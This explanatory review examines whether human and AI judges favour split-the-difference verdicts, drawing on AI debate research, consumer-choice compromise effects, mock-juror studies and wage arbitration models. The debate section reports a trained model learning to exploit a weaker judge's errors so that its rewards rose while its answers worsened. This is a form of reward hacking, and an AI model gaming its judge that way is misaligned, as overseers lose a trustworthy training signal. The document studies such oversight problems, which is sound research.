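# Split-the-difference verdicts: do AI judges favour compromise between opposing advocates?

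## What a split-the-difference verdict is and when it is wrong

A split-the-difference verdict is a decision that lies nearer the middle of two opposing positions than the evidence warrants. Arbitrators and juries have long had a reputation for giving each side something after hearing two capable advocates. The same concern now arises in artificial intelligence research, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or another AI system. Most of these experiments use large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict and produce text. The evidence on whether such judges favour the middle is mixed, and it depends heavily on which verdicts they are allowed to give.

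### Debate as a method of oversight

Researchers stage these arguments because they expect AI systems to outgrow the people who check them. Scalable oversight is the general name for methods by which weaker supervisors check the work of stronger AI systems, and debate is one of them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a game between two AI debaters. Most experiments since then have used a version that runs as follows:

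1. The experimenter poses a question with two possible answers.
2. Each debater receives one of the answers to defend, whether or not it is right.
3. The debaters argue over several rounds, and each reads what the other wrote in earlier rounds.
4. The judge reads the transcript and gives a verdict.
5. If the debate serves as training, the winner earns a reward at the loser's expense.

In the original proposal, by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. In their holiday example, one debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge knew none of this at the start and only has to follow the exchange until one side runs out of replies. The method rests on the claim that lying is harder than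 refuting a lie. To test this claim, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, with no opponent. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where the human cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

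The judge's habits matter because its verdict is the training signal. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opposing critic, the trained model's rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. The direction of the errors also matters. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

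### Five forms of splitting

People use "splitting the difference" for at least five kinds of verdict, and each needs a verdict format that leaves room for it.

| Form | Example | Where it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| An amount between two demands | A union asks for 8%, the employer offers 2%, and the arbitrator awards 5% | Wherever the judge may name any figure |
| A middle option chosen from three | A jury that could convict of murder, convict of manslaughter or acquit settles on manslaughter | Wherever the options include one between the extremes |
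| A declared tie | A judge who compares two answers calls them equal | Comparisons that offer a tie |
| A credence near one half | A judge puts the probability that side A is right at 55% | Wherever the judge states a probability or a confidence |
| A middling score | A judge gives most essays 3 out of 5 | Rating scales |

A finding about one form of split-the-difference verdict may not hold for another. An arbitrator who awards 5% may be certain that 5% is the right figure. A credence is the probability a judge gives to one side being right, so a credence of one half expresses doubt about a question that may have a single right answer. A tie may mean either that the two answers are equally good or that the judge cannot tell which is better. A middling score rates one answer on its own. Raters who avoid the ends of a scale show what psychologists call central tendency bias, and *Auditing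 Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies that found it in LLMs.

The judging format alone can change how often a judge appears to split the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared pointwise judging, where the judge scores each answer alone, with pairwise judging, where the judge compares two answers side by side. On the same set of answer pairs, pointwise judging produced ties 59.8% of the time and pairwise judging 3.9%. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges assess 15,406 answers in five formats. The choice of format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often two answers received the same score, and the choice of judge for 0.4%. The effect of format is partly arithmetic, since a judge who can only accept or reject must give the same score to at least half of all randomly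 drawn pairs. Neither experiment involved opposing advocates, but both show that a raw count of ties is weak evidence of a judge's own tendency to compromise.

The wording of the prompt has a similar effect. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o often picked one of the two answers to questions on which people disagree, unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral answer.

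A forced choice, in which the judge must pick one side and cannot declare a tie, prevents middle verdicts but only hides the judge's tendency towards them. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose a judge under forced choice picks A 60% of the time and B 40%. A judge who would never call a tie could produce those figures. So could one who, if allowed, would call a tie half the time, pick A 30% of the time and pick B 20%, and who splits those ties 3 to 2 in favour of A when forced to choose. Every tie rate from zero to just short of 100% fits the same record of picks, so no number of forced choices can reveal the true rate.

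Averaging votes can also produce a middle score, even when no single vote is a compromise. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate votes on each answer and used the average as the reward, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75. Four out of eight would give 0.5.

### When the middle is right

A verdict in the middle is often correct. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the judge should report a credence of one half. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Before hearing any argument, when they had almost no evidence, the judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates.

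Ties can also be correct, and some judges fail to give them. Gondara and colleagues included 4,000 comparisons of identical answers. Two of their LLM judges declared a tie in 95.8% and 99.6% of these cases. The third did so in only 42.3%, and otherwise mostly favoured the copy that came first.

When the dispute is over an amount, the right answer may lie between the two demands. Suppose a union asks for an 8% raise and the employer offers 2%. If comparable employers have raised wages by 5%, an award of 5% is right, even though it is exactly halfway between the two. If they have raised wages by 7%, the same award is two points too low. We need outside evidence to tell whether an award is sound or just splits the difference.

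Irving and colleagues proposed that judges reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, for example because Bali and Alaska may be too different to rank. They required this argument because debate becomes useless if a debater can win every time by pleading that nothing is certain. A judge that favours compromise would make that plea too easy to win.

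A verdict's error is its distance from what the evidence warrants, regardless of how far it is from either side's position.

### Shrinkage

For credences this distance has a simple formula. Let p be the credence in side A that the evidence warrants. A judge who shrinks pulls p towards one half:

reported credence = λ/2 + (1 − λ)p

The number λ (lambda) measures how strongly the judge's report is pulled toward one half. At λ = 0 the judge reports p exactly, and at λ = 1 it reports one half whatever the evidence.

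If a judge starts from even odds and hears evidence that favours A by 4 to 1, the warranted credence in A is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A judge with λ = 0.5 reports 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, as if the evidence favoured A by a little under 2 to 1. The judge still picks A, because any λ between 0 and 1 keeps the credence on the same side of one half. A shrinking judge therefore makes the same picks as an accurate one and gets the same number right.

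The loss shows up in the probabilities. A common measure is the squared gap between the reported credence and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if A is right and 0 if B is. A is right with probability 0.8, so the expected error is:

- for a report of 0.8: 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16
- for a report of 0.65: 0.8 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.1825

The increase of 0.0225 is the square of 0.15, the gap between the two reports. In general, the increase equals λ²(p − ½)², so shrinkage adds nothing when the evidence is balanced and adds the most when it is overwhelming.

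Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalises the same fault. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability it placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time it prolonged the debate. A judge gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. The judge in the example would lose about 0.08 on average by reporting 0.65, which is more than the 0.05 deducted for another round of argument.

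The formula also applies to amounts if the midpoint of the two demands replaces one half. If the demands are 2% and 8% and the evidence supports 7%, an arbitrator with λ = 0.5 awards 6%.

A judge could shrink because it draws few samples, even if it has no preference for compromise. In the Bayesian Sampler model, from the psychology of probability, a person estimates a probability by drawing a few samples from memory or imagination and blending them with a prior expectation centred on one half. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied this model to LLMs in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. For N samples and a prior of strength β, the average judgement follows the shrinkage formula with λ = 2β/(N + 2β). With β = 1, two samples give λ = 0.5, and eighteen give 0.1. Zhu and Griffiths asked four LLMs for the probabilities of weather and political events and found human-like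 distortions, with less shrinkage in the larger models. Their data could not separate this explanation from one based on random noise, and the models, which included GPT-4, are now several generations old.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a related pattern in which every model tested moved its credences less than the evidence required, for reasons that remain unclear. The models answered without hearing opposing advocates, so extending the result to debate judges is an inference.

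Judges can also err in the opposite direction and report credences more extreme than the evidence warrants (a negative λ). The human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were overconfident, most of all when they claimed more than 80% confidence, while those in Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, were underconfident. Researchers therefore need to measure drift towards the middle in each setting rather than assume it.

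### What a fair test needs

A fair test requires the experimenter to know the right answer, or at least to have an independent estimate of what the evidence supports. Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the same answer, and did not show the judges the text. Wage disputes have no known right answer, so a researcher must separately estimate what the facts of each case justify. Without that estimate, an award at the midpoint is weak evidence of splitting the difference, because the parties may have set their demands at equal distances from the figure they both expected.

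Even when the correct answer is known, a single verdict can't show that a judge is wrongly splitting the difference, because 0.65 may be the right credence given the evidence. Researchers instead measure calibration, which is how closely a judge's stated credences match how often it is right. If the favoured side is right in 80% of the cases where a judge says 65%, the judge is shrinking its credences towards 50%. But a judge can ignore all the evidence and still be perfectly calibrated, for example by saying 50% every time on a set of questions where each side is right half the time.

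One reason to vary the strength of the advocates is that when both sides always argue equally well, a run of close verdicts may show only that the judge followed the arguments. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters of differing persuasiveness from four LLMs, and had each defend both right and wrong answers. They wanted to know whether better debaters lead judges to the truth, but their design would also show whether judges' credences move as far as they should when one side has a much stronger case.

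The verdict format must also let judges answer between the two sides. Khan and colleagues' LLM judges had to pick one answer, which hides any shift toward the middle. Their human judges gave confidences between 5% and 95%, so even a judge who was certain could not report full certainty. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick an answer and give a confidence from 0 to 100, before and after the debate, so readers can see how far each judge moved.

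Many LLM judges favour whichever side appears in a particular position, so experimenters often show them each pair twice, with the order reversed. This precaution can make position bias look like compromise, because a judge that always picks the first speaker awards one win to each side, which averages to an even verdict. Gondara and colleagues gave half a point to every comparison without a consistent winner across the two orders, and they warn that this pulls the results of indecisive judges towards 0.5. Zhang and colleagues show how to avoid the confusion by keeping the two verdicts separate. If the judge's bias is equally strong in both orders, the average of the two log-odds (the logarithm of the odds the judge gives A over B) reflects its preference between the sides, and half the difference between them measures its position bias.

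## The compromise effect in shoppers, mock jurors and language models

Marketing researchers and psychologists have studied the appeal of middle options since the 1980s, in experiments where they control which options people see. One of their findings, the compromise effect, is that an option is chosen more often when the set of options changes so that it lies in the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the effect and found it among students choosing consumer products. If judges behave like these shoppers, the list of permitted verdicts could shift a decision towards the middle without any change in the evidence.

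### The camera experiment

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) showed students pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a shop catalogue. One group of 106 chose between two cameras. Another group of 115 chose among the same two and a third, much more expensive model.

| Camera | Price | Share with two on offer | Share with three on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
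| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

Among the students who picked one of the two cheaper cameras, the share choosing the 3000i rose from 50% to 72%.

Economists usually assume that each buyer attaches a value to every option and picks the one with the highest value. If so, adding an option can never raise another option's share, because the new option can only take buyers away. Choice theorists call this rule regularity. The 3000i's overall share rose from 50% to 57%, but with groups this small, a seven-point rise could easily be chance. A compromise effect can also occur even when regularity holds.

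The camera result clearly breaks a different rule, Simonson and Tversky's betweenness inequality. Under this rule, a new option at one end of the range should take more share from the middle option than from the one at the far end. People who most want the $469.99 camera would mostly have bought the $239.99 one if that were the best on offer. If all of the new camera's 21% share had come from the $239.99 camera, the shares would have been 50%, 29% and 21%, from cheapest to most expensive. Instead, the cheapest camera lost 28 points and the middle one gained 7.

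Simonson had already found the same pattern in a study of 372 students and five kinds of product. He compared the shares of eleven options when they were in the middle and when they were not. Being in the middle added 17.5 percentage points on average, and nine of the eleven increases were statistically significant. For some products, he always offered three options but shifted the whole range. Among students who chose either the 16-function or the 24-function calculator, 51% chose the 16-function model when it was in the middle of a range from 8 to 24 functions, and 37% chose it when it was at the low end of a range from 16 to 32.

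A middle option sometimes takes its share mainly from one extreme. Simonson and Tversky offered students a cheap Emerson cassette player at $39.99 and a top Sony model at $149.99, and the students split 51% to 49%. When a $64.99 Sony was added, 48% chose it, the Emerson's share fell to 9%, and the top model kept 43%. Students seemed to avoid the lowest quality but not the highest price. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization, and *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice* (2004) treats it and the compromise effect as two forms of the same aversion to extremes. A judge who fears one kind of mistake more than another might likewise abandon one side's position without moving away from the other's.

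### How the attraction effect differs

The compromise effect is easy to confuse with the attraction effect, in which adding a plainly inferior option raises the share of the option it most resembles. Simonson offered students a choice between a beer at $1.90 with a quality rating of 65 and another at $2.80 with a rating of 75, and 31% chose the cheaper one. When he added a third beer that was also rated 65 but cost $2.20, so that nobody had a reason to buy it, the share of the $1.90 beer rose to 43%. This increase violates regularity, the principle that adding an option cannot raise the share of an existing one.

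The attraction effect needs a decoy, which is worse than one of the original options in at least one respect and better in none. The compromise effect needs a more extreme option, like the third camera, which was better than the other two and cost more. In a dispute, a decoy would be a weaker version of one side's proposal, while the compromise effect would need a proposal more extreme than one side's. Some researchers have failed to reproduce the attraction effect in people, while others report that it returns when experimenters keep to the original design.

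### Why people choose the middle

Simonson's explanation is that people who are unsure what they want choose the option they can best defend. The middle option is easy to defend because it gives some weight to both attributes. It is also the safest choice for someone who does not know what the audience prefers, because it can't be very far from anyone's favourite. If so, a judge who must publish reasons should choose the middle option more often than a judge who votes in secret.

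His tests of this prediction gave mixed results. He told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them, and he promised the others confidentiality. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was significantly stronger among those who expected an evaluation. In the main study, the difference averaged only 2.6 points and was not significant. Simonson points out that the warning made less impression on students at two of the three universities, and that the difference was significant at the third, his own. The attraction effect, by contrast, was stronger in both studies among students who expected an evaluation.

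In a further experiment that may explain the weak result, Simonson asked 100 students to predict how a class would react to particular choices. The students expected a middle option to draw less criticism, but they did not expect it to be easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or as settling for mediocrity. If judges are similar, a judge who fears complaints from the losing side will tend to choose the middle, but a judge who has to argue for the verdict gains little by doing so. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) reports that the influence of having to justify a choice also depends on how evenly an option scores across its attributes.

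Written reasons might at least expose the habit. When Simonson had 21 students think aloud as they chose, most of those who took the middle option gave its position as their reason, saying things like "I'll take the middle alternative". A judge whose opinion justifies an award by its distance from the two demands, rather than by the evidence, is reasoning in the same way.

Simonson and Tversky prefer an explanation based on people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. They suggest that people comparing options likewise weigh disadvantages more heavily than advantages. This would favour the middle option, which has only small disadvantages compared with either extreme, while each extreme has one large disadvantage compared with the other.

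Their model measures how far an option stands above the worst option on each attribute, and applies a function f that rises steeply at first and then flattens. With equal weights on the two attributes, the value of an option is:

value = f(lead on attribute 1) + f(lead on attribute 2)

Take the square root as f, and three options x, y and z with scores of (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0).

| Option | Value when only x and y are on offer | Value when z is added |
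|---|---|---|
| x (0, 2) | √0 + √1 = 1 | √0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| y (1, 1) | √1 + √0 = 1 | √1 + √1 = 2 |
| z (2, 0) | not offered | √2 + √0 ≈ 1.41 |

On their own, x and y tie. Adding z lowers the worst score on the second attribute from 1 to 0, which puts y above the worst score on both attributes, and y wins. If f is a straight line for the second attribute, the result is polarization, with x and y still tied at 2 each and z behind at 1.41.

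If the losses explanation is right, a duty to write reasons should make little difference, because comparing the verdicts produces the compromise effect. How the judge compares them should matter more. Simonson and Tversky expect people to obey the betweenness inequality more often when they evaluate each option on its own merits. A judge who measures each verdict against the evidence before comparing them should therefore be less prone to the effect.

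The options may also carry information. A shopper who knows nothing about cameras, except that his needs are ordinary, can sensibly guess that the middle of the range will suit him. On this view, the compromise effect is often not a mistake. It should fade once the judge knows the facts, or knows that the list of options was drawn up for other reasons. Requiring written reasons would help only if it made the judge ask what the list is evidence of. Simonson and Tversky tested the idea by showing every student five cameras, including the original three, before they chose from a set of two or three. The compromise effect remained even though all the students now knew what was on the market. This is evidence against the information account for cameras. The account could still apply to jurors, who might reasonably wonder whether prosecutors would have included a charge that nobody took seriously.

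### Mock jurors

Across five experiments on legal decisions, Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found that people judged the same option more favourably when it was in the middle of the list than when it was at one end. In one set of experiments, mock jurors who chose to convict had either two or three grades of homicide to choose from, because the number differs between jurisdictions. Brest (2006) describes this set in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship* and calls the effects of the list strong.

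The design holds the facts constant, so it avoids the main weakness of real cases, where the charges differ because the crimes do. Whether a killing was murder or manslaughter should not depend on whether the jury could also have convicted the defendant of a more serious crime. If the balance between the two verdicts shifts when the list of available verdicts changes, at least one group of jurors has got it wrong. The experiment can't show whether it was the group with the longer list or the shorter one, because nobody has an independent measure of the right verdict.

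An older experiment shows how much the list of available verdicts can influence mock jurors. Kaplan and Simon's *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* describes a study in which the psychologist Neil Vidmar gave mock jurors a shooting case. When the only alternative to acquittal was first-degree murder, 54% voted to acquit, compared with 8% when they could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter.

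This 46-point drop is weaker evidence for a compromise effect than it looks. A juror who believed from the start that the crime was manslaughter would have had no accurate verdict on the short list, and could reasonably have acquitted rather than convict of first-degree murder. The same juror would choose manslaughter from the long list even with no preference for middle options. Vidmar's result does show that when the middle verdicts are removed, jurors who would have chosen them vote for one of the extremes instead, and in this case many acquitted.

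Researchers disagree about how far such experiments apply to real courts. Brest thinks that laboratory studies of legal decisions raise questions about method and about whether the results hold outside the laboratory. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2015), in *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions*, argue that irrelevant context should have more influence in real cases, because judges are busy and lawyers give them a lot of distracting material. Simple experiments would therefore give only a lower limit on that influence.

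Bordalo and colleagues propose that people give too much weight to whatever stands out against the average of the options in view. Suppose a shopper thinks a French wine is worth $30 and an Australian one $20, and the shop charges $20 for the French wine and $10 for the Australian. The prices differ by a larger proportion than the quality does, so the shopper pays most attention to price and buys the Australian wine. If the shop adds a third wine, as good as the French one but priced at $30, the average price rises to $20. The French wine's price no longer stands out but its quality does, so the shopper switches to it. This is an attraction effect, and Bordalo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to judges choosing among legal remedies.

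They also cite an experiment with federal magistrate judges, who read about a man who had lost the use of his legs after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some of the judges first had to rule on a hopeless motion to dismiss the case because it was worth less than $75,000. Almost all rejected the motion, but they then awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million from judges who had not seen it. Irrelevant numbers evidently can influence trained judges. But the awards moved towards a low figure rather than a middle one, so the experiment supports the general claim about context but provides little evidence about compromise.

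Neither line of argument replaces a test with real juries, who hear live advocates, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together. The experiments by Kelman and colleagues are good evidence that the list of available verdicts can sway people who know the facts of a case, but weaker evidence about how often it changes the outcome of a trial.

### Language models as choosers

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) reports the most detailed test on language models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six jobs, from welder to social psychologist. For the nursing job, one candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the other had the reverse. They told the models that the two skills were equally important, then added a third candidate and measured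 how the choice between the original two changed.

They mainly looked for the attraction effect and found it in both models. Adding a decoy slightly worse than one of the candidates made GPT-3.5 favour that candidate more in all six jobs, and GPT-4 in five. Including a detailed warning about the effect in the prompt made no significant difference on average.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried every other combination of qualifications for the third candidate and found evidence of a compromise effect, which was strong in GPT-4 and weaker in GPT-3.5. For example, when the third candidate had one year of the first skill and eight of the second, the candidate with three and six became the middle option and was more likely to get the job. All three candidates have nine years' experience in total. A recruiter who values balance has a good reason to reject the newcomer, but the original two, with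 three and six years and six and three, are equally balanced, so adding the newcomer doesn't justify a shift from one to the other.

The models answered with a single letter and gave no reasons, so the effect in GPT-4 did not depend on having to write a justification. This fits the losses explanation better than Simonson's, but it is not decisive, because a model trained on human text could reproduce people's choices without the motives behind them.

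Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four context effects: compromise, attraction, similarity (a new option takes share from the one it most resembles) and repulsion (an inferior option makes a similar but better one less popular). The models showed all four, although the positions of the third option that produced them differed somewhat from those that do so in people. They also asked the models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, and context affected these answers too. Asking a model to set out the arguments on each side, as a judge's written opinion does, may therefore not prevent these effects.

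### The middle of a list

A model may also choose the middle option because it is listed second. This preference is separate from compromise, since the option listed second can be the most extreme of the three.

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested how the order of options affects the choices of GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. They asked the models to pick the strongest of several CVs or the best paint colour for a child's room, and showed each set of similar options in every order. When set to give its most likely answer, GPT-4o-mini always chose the second of three plain colours. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second of three harsh colours in 83% of cases. With CVs, GPT-4o-mini preferred the second at three of the four quality levels. Llama 3 8B showed no such preference, and with fairly good colours it chose the first and last equally often and never the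 middle. When all the options were of high quality, the models tended to favour the first.

Such a preference would be fairly harmless if it only broke ties. Yin and colleagues tested this by asking models to choose between pairs of options many times, with more randomness in their answers. In their example, option a is worth 5 to the model, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so each wins half the time when the two orders are used equally, and the model looks indifferent. If random noise shifts the first option's value by up to 0.4 in either direction, a wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, while b wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first. This difference reveals the preference for b that the order had hidden. In the colour experiments, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level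 showed a hidden preference, so position can lead a model to pick the option it otherwise ranks lower.

If a judge model chooses from the list "side A, tie, side B" and tends to pick the second option, it will declare more ties even if it has no tendency to compromise. The experimenter can test for this by changing the order. Valkanova and Yordanov averaged their results over all six orders of the three candidates, so a preference for the second position can't account for the compromise effect they saw in GPT-4.

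### Do human results carry over?

Results from shoppers and jurors are a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model real people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to respond as each person would. Across 19 new studies and 164 outcomes, the correlation between these "digital twins" and their human counterparts averaged only 0.20. The twins' average answers differed significantly from the people's on 105 of the outcomes. In an earlier test with the same pool of people, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the people showed.

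Peng and colleagues list hyper-rationality among five ways in which the twins distort human behaviour. A hyper-rational model might show a weaker compromise effect than the people it imitates. The hiring experiments suggest that GPT-4 was not rational enough to avoid the effect, but imitating a shopper and choosing as a recruiter are different tasks, and neither involves hearing two advocates. GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B are also several generations behind the models of late 2026, so we can infer little from them about the size of the effect in current judges.

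### The missing third verdict

The compromise effect needs at least three options, but two advocates normally present only two. It can occur only where the rules allow a middle verdict, such as a tie, a lesser offence or an award between the two demands.

One possible exception comes from Simonson, who asked students to choose between two calculator batteries, one that lasted 12 hours with a 2% chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4% chance. When he described only these two, 57% chose the 12-hour battery. That share was 66% when he also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk of corrosion, which made the 12-hour battery the middle one. It was 40% when the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours instead, which made the 14-hour battery the middle one. An advocate might use the same device in a forced choice, by describing a position more extreme than his own so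 that his own looks moderate. None of the experiments on language models tested this with opposing advocates.

Adding a middle verdict to a dispute also differs from the camera experiment, where the 3000i was on offer from the start and gained share when a new extreme appeared. A new middle verdict will take some share from the two sides even if the judge is perfectly accurate, because it will sometimes be the right answer. To detect a compromise effect, an experimenter would have to give judges the same debate with two lists of verdicts, with one verdict in the middle of the first list and at the end of the second.

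## Labour arbitrators deciding simulated wage disputes

In wage arbitration, a union and an employer who cannot agree on pay in a new contract put their cases to an outsider, whose decision binds them both. It is most common in the public sector, where many governments consider strikes too disruptive. Under conventional arbitration, the ordinary form, the arbitrator may award any amount, so a verdict between the two sides' positions is always available.

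Critics have long complained that arbitrators halve the gap between the two final offers. If they do, a union that lowers its demand from 10% to 8% before the hearing reduces its award by one percentage point, and neither side has any reason to make concessions. Economists call this the chilling of bargaining. It was the main argument for final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's offer unchanged. Arbitrators tend to disagree. *Interest arbitration*, the National Academy of Arbitrators' summary of a conference session on the subject, describes the worry as unfounded, though arbitrators have an interest in reaching that conclusion.

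Bloom (1986), in *Empirical Models of Arbitrator Behavior Under Conventional Arbitration*, gives three reasons why an arbitrator might split the difference. Compromise looks fair to both sides, who may hire the arbitrator again. It takes less work than studying the facts. And the offers may contain useful information about what settlement would work. The wish to be hired again is a strong motive under procedures like New Jersey's, which Farber and Bazerman (1984) describe in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*. For police and fire disputes, a state commission sends the parties a list of seven arbitrators, and each side strikes out three names and ranks the other four. An arbitrator who angers either unions or employers will soon stop getting cases. But Farber and Bazerman add that an arbitrator's professional reputation also depends on awards that fit the facts.

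### Why real awards cannot settle the question

Farber (1981), in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, explains why comparing past awards with the midpoints of the offers is a misleading test of whether arbitrators split the difference. Suppose an arbitrator ignores the offers and always awards the raise that comparable employers give. In one town that figure is 4%, and both sides know it, so the employer offers 2% and the union asks for 6%. In another town the figure is 7%, and the offers are 5% and 9%. The arbitrator awards 4% and 7%, the same as an arbitrator who always chose the midpoint.

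Farber argues that the award the parties expect shapes their offers, rather than the reverse. Both explanations predict the same data, so collecting more of it cannot show which is correct. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Farber accepts that an arbitrator who does respond to the offers can chill bargaining. He proposes a closed-offer procedure, which makes the award independent of the parties' negotiating positions.

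Farber and Bazerman point out two further obstacles. Records of conventional arbitration rarely include the final offers. The parties also know facts that researchers don't and take them into account in their offers, so an award may seem to follow the offers when it really follows those facts.

In 1984 Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom tried to get around these problems with records from New Jersey, where police pay disputes went to final-offer arbitration unless both sides agreed to the conventional kind. The same arbitrators heard both kinds of case, so the researchers could check whether the arbitrators gave the facts the same weight in each. The weights matched in simple versions of the statistical model but not in more detailed ones, and Bloom later described the test as weak.

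Some indirect evidence suggests that arbitrators neither simply average the two offers nor look only at the facts. In *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (1987), Bloom notes that if arbitrators only averaged the offers, each side would make the most extreme offer it could and every dispute would end in arbitration. In practice, fewer than a third of disputes do, and the final offers are typically no more than a few percentage points apart. If arbitrators looked only at the facts, the parties would not need to state final positions at all.

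### The weighted-award model

An arbitrator may also give some weight to the offers and some to the facts. Bazerman and Farber (1985), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, turned this idea into a model, which in its simplest form is:

award = w × (midpoint of the offers) + (1 − w) × (award the facts suggest)

This is the shrinkage formula for amounts, with w in place of λ. The arbitrator ignores the offers when w = 0 and awards their midpoint regardless of the facts when w = 1.

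In this formula, Farber's problem arises when the parties place their offers evenly around the award the facts suggest. The midpoint then equals that award, so the result is the same for every value of w.

Farber and Bazerman derive the model by assuming that an arbitrator who wants more work faces two penalties, one for departing from the facts and one for departing from the offers. Each penalty grows with the square of the distance. If F is the award the facts suggest, M is the midpoint of the offers, and both sides' offers matter equally, the total penalty is (1 − w)(award − F)² + w(award − M)², plus an amount that does not depend on the award. The weighted average above minimises this total.

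They expected w, the weight an arbitrator gives the offers, to fall as the offers move apart. Two sides who are a point apart have almost agreed, and an award far outside that range will annoy them both. If they are twelve points apart, the offers are a much weaker guide to what either would accept, so the arbitrator has to rely on the facts.

### Twenty-five invented disputes

To measure w, Bazerman and Farber invented disputes in which the offers were unrelated to the facts. They mailed the same 25 cases to every member of the National Academy of Arbitrators and to people at a regional meeting of the American Arbitration Association. They sent 584 packs and received 64 usable replies, with 1,522 awards in total. On average, respondents had decided 886 arbitration cases of all kinds, 29 of them about the terms of new contracts. A larger survey of Academy members found averages of 295 and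 13, so the respondents were unusually experienced.

Each case was a short paragraph about a private company and its union, with wages as the only open issue. Seven items varied from case to case, and each had five levels:

| Item | Levels |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 7% to 15% |
| Average rise in comparable contracts | 6% to 14% |
| Local wage for similar workers | 87% to 115% of the industry's national wage |
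| Present wage | 96.5% to 102.5% of the national wage |
| Company's finances | terrible, poor, fair, good or excellent |
| Employer's final offer | 104% to 110% of the national wage |
| Union's final offer | 111.5% to 117.5% of the national wage |

Each level appeared in five of the 25 cases, and the levels were arranged so that the items' rankings were uncorrelated. A generous pair of offers was therefore as likely to appear with facts favouring the employer as with facts favouring the union.

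One case concerned a radio and broadcasting company in a town of 102,000 people. Its workers earned $8.44 an hour, slightly more than similar workers locally and nationally. Inflation was 11%, the company's outlook was fair, and comparable contracts were giving rises of about 8%. The employer offered 1.4% and the union wanted 13.2%. The arbitrators awarded 7.9% on average, close to both the comparable rises and the 7.3% midpoint between the two offers. One case cannot show which of the two they followed, but 25 cases with different combinations of these figures can.

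Bazerman and Farber first analysed the 59 arbitrators who had decided every case. The facts alone explained 43% of the variation in awards, and the midpoint alone explained 20%. With a single value of w, the weight on the offers, for all cases, the estimate was 0.36, so the facts had nearly twice the weight of the offers. The most influential fact was the wage rise in comparable contracts, where an extra point raised the award the facts suggested by about half a point. Bad company finances lowered that award by two points, while good finances raised it by about one.

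The estimates also confirmed that w falls as the offers move apart. Bazerman and Farber used a curve, w = exp(−0.08 − 14.4 × gap), where a gap of ten points is 0.10. Farber and Bazerman later fitted a straight line, w = 0.25 − 1.69 × gap, to the data from all 64 arbitrators.

| Gap between the offers (percentage points) | w, first estimate | w, later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
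| 4.0 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| 6.8 (average) | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
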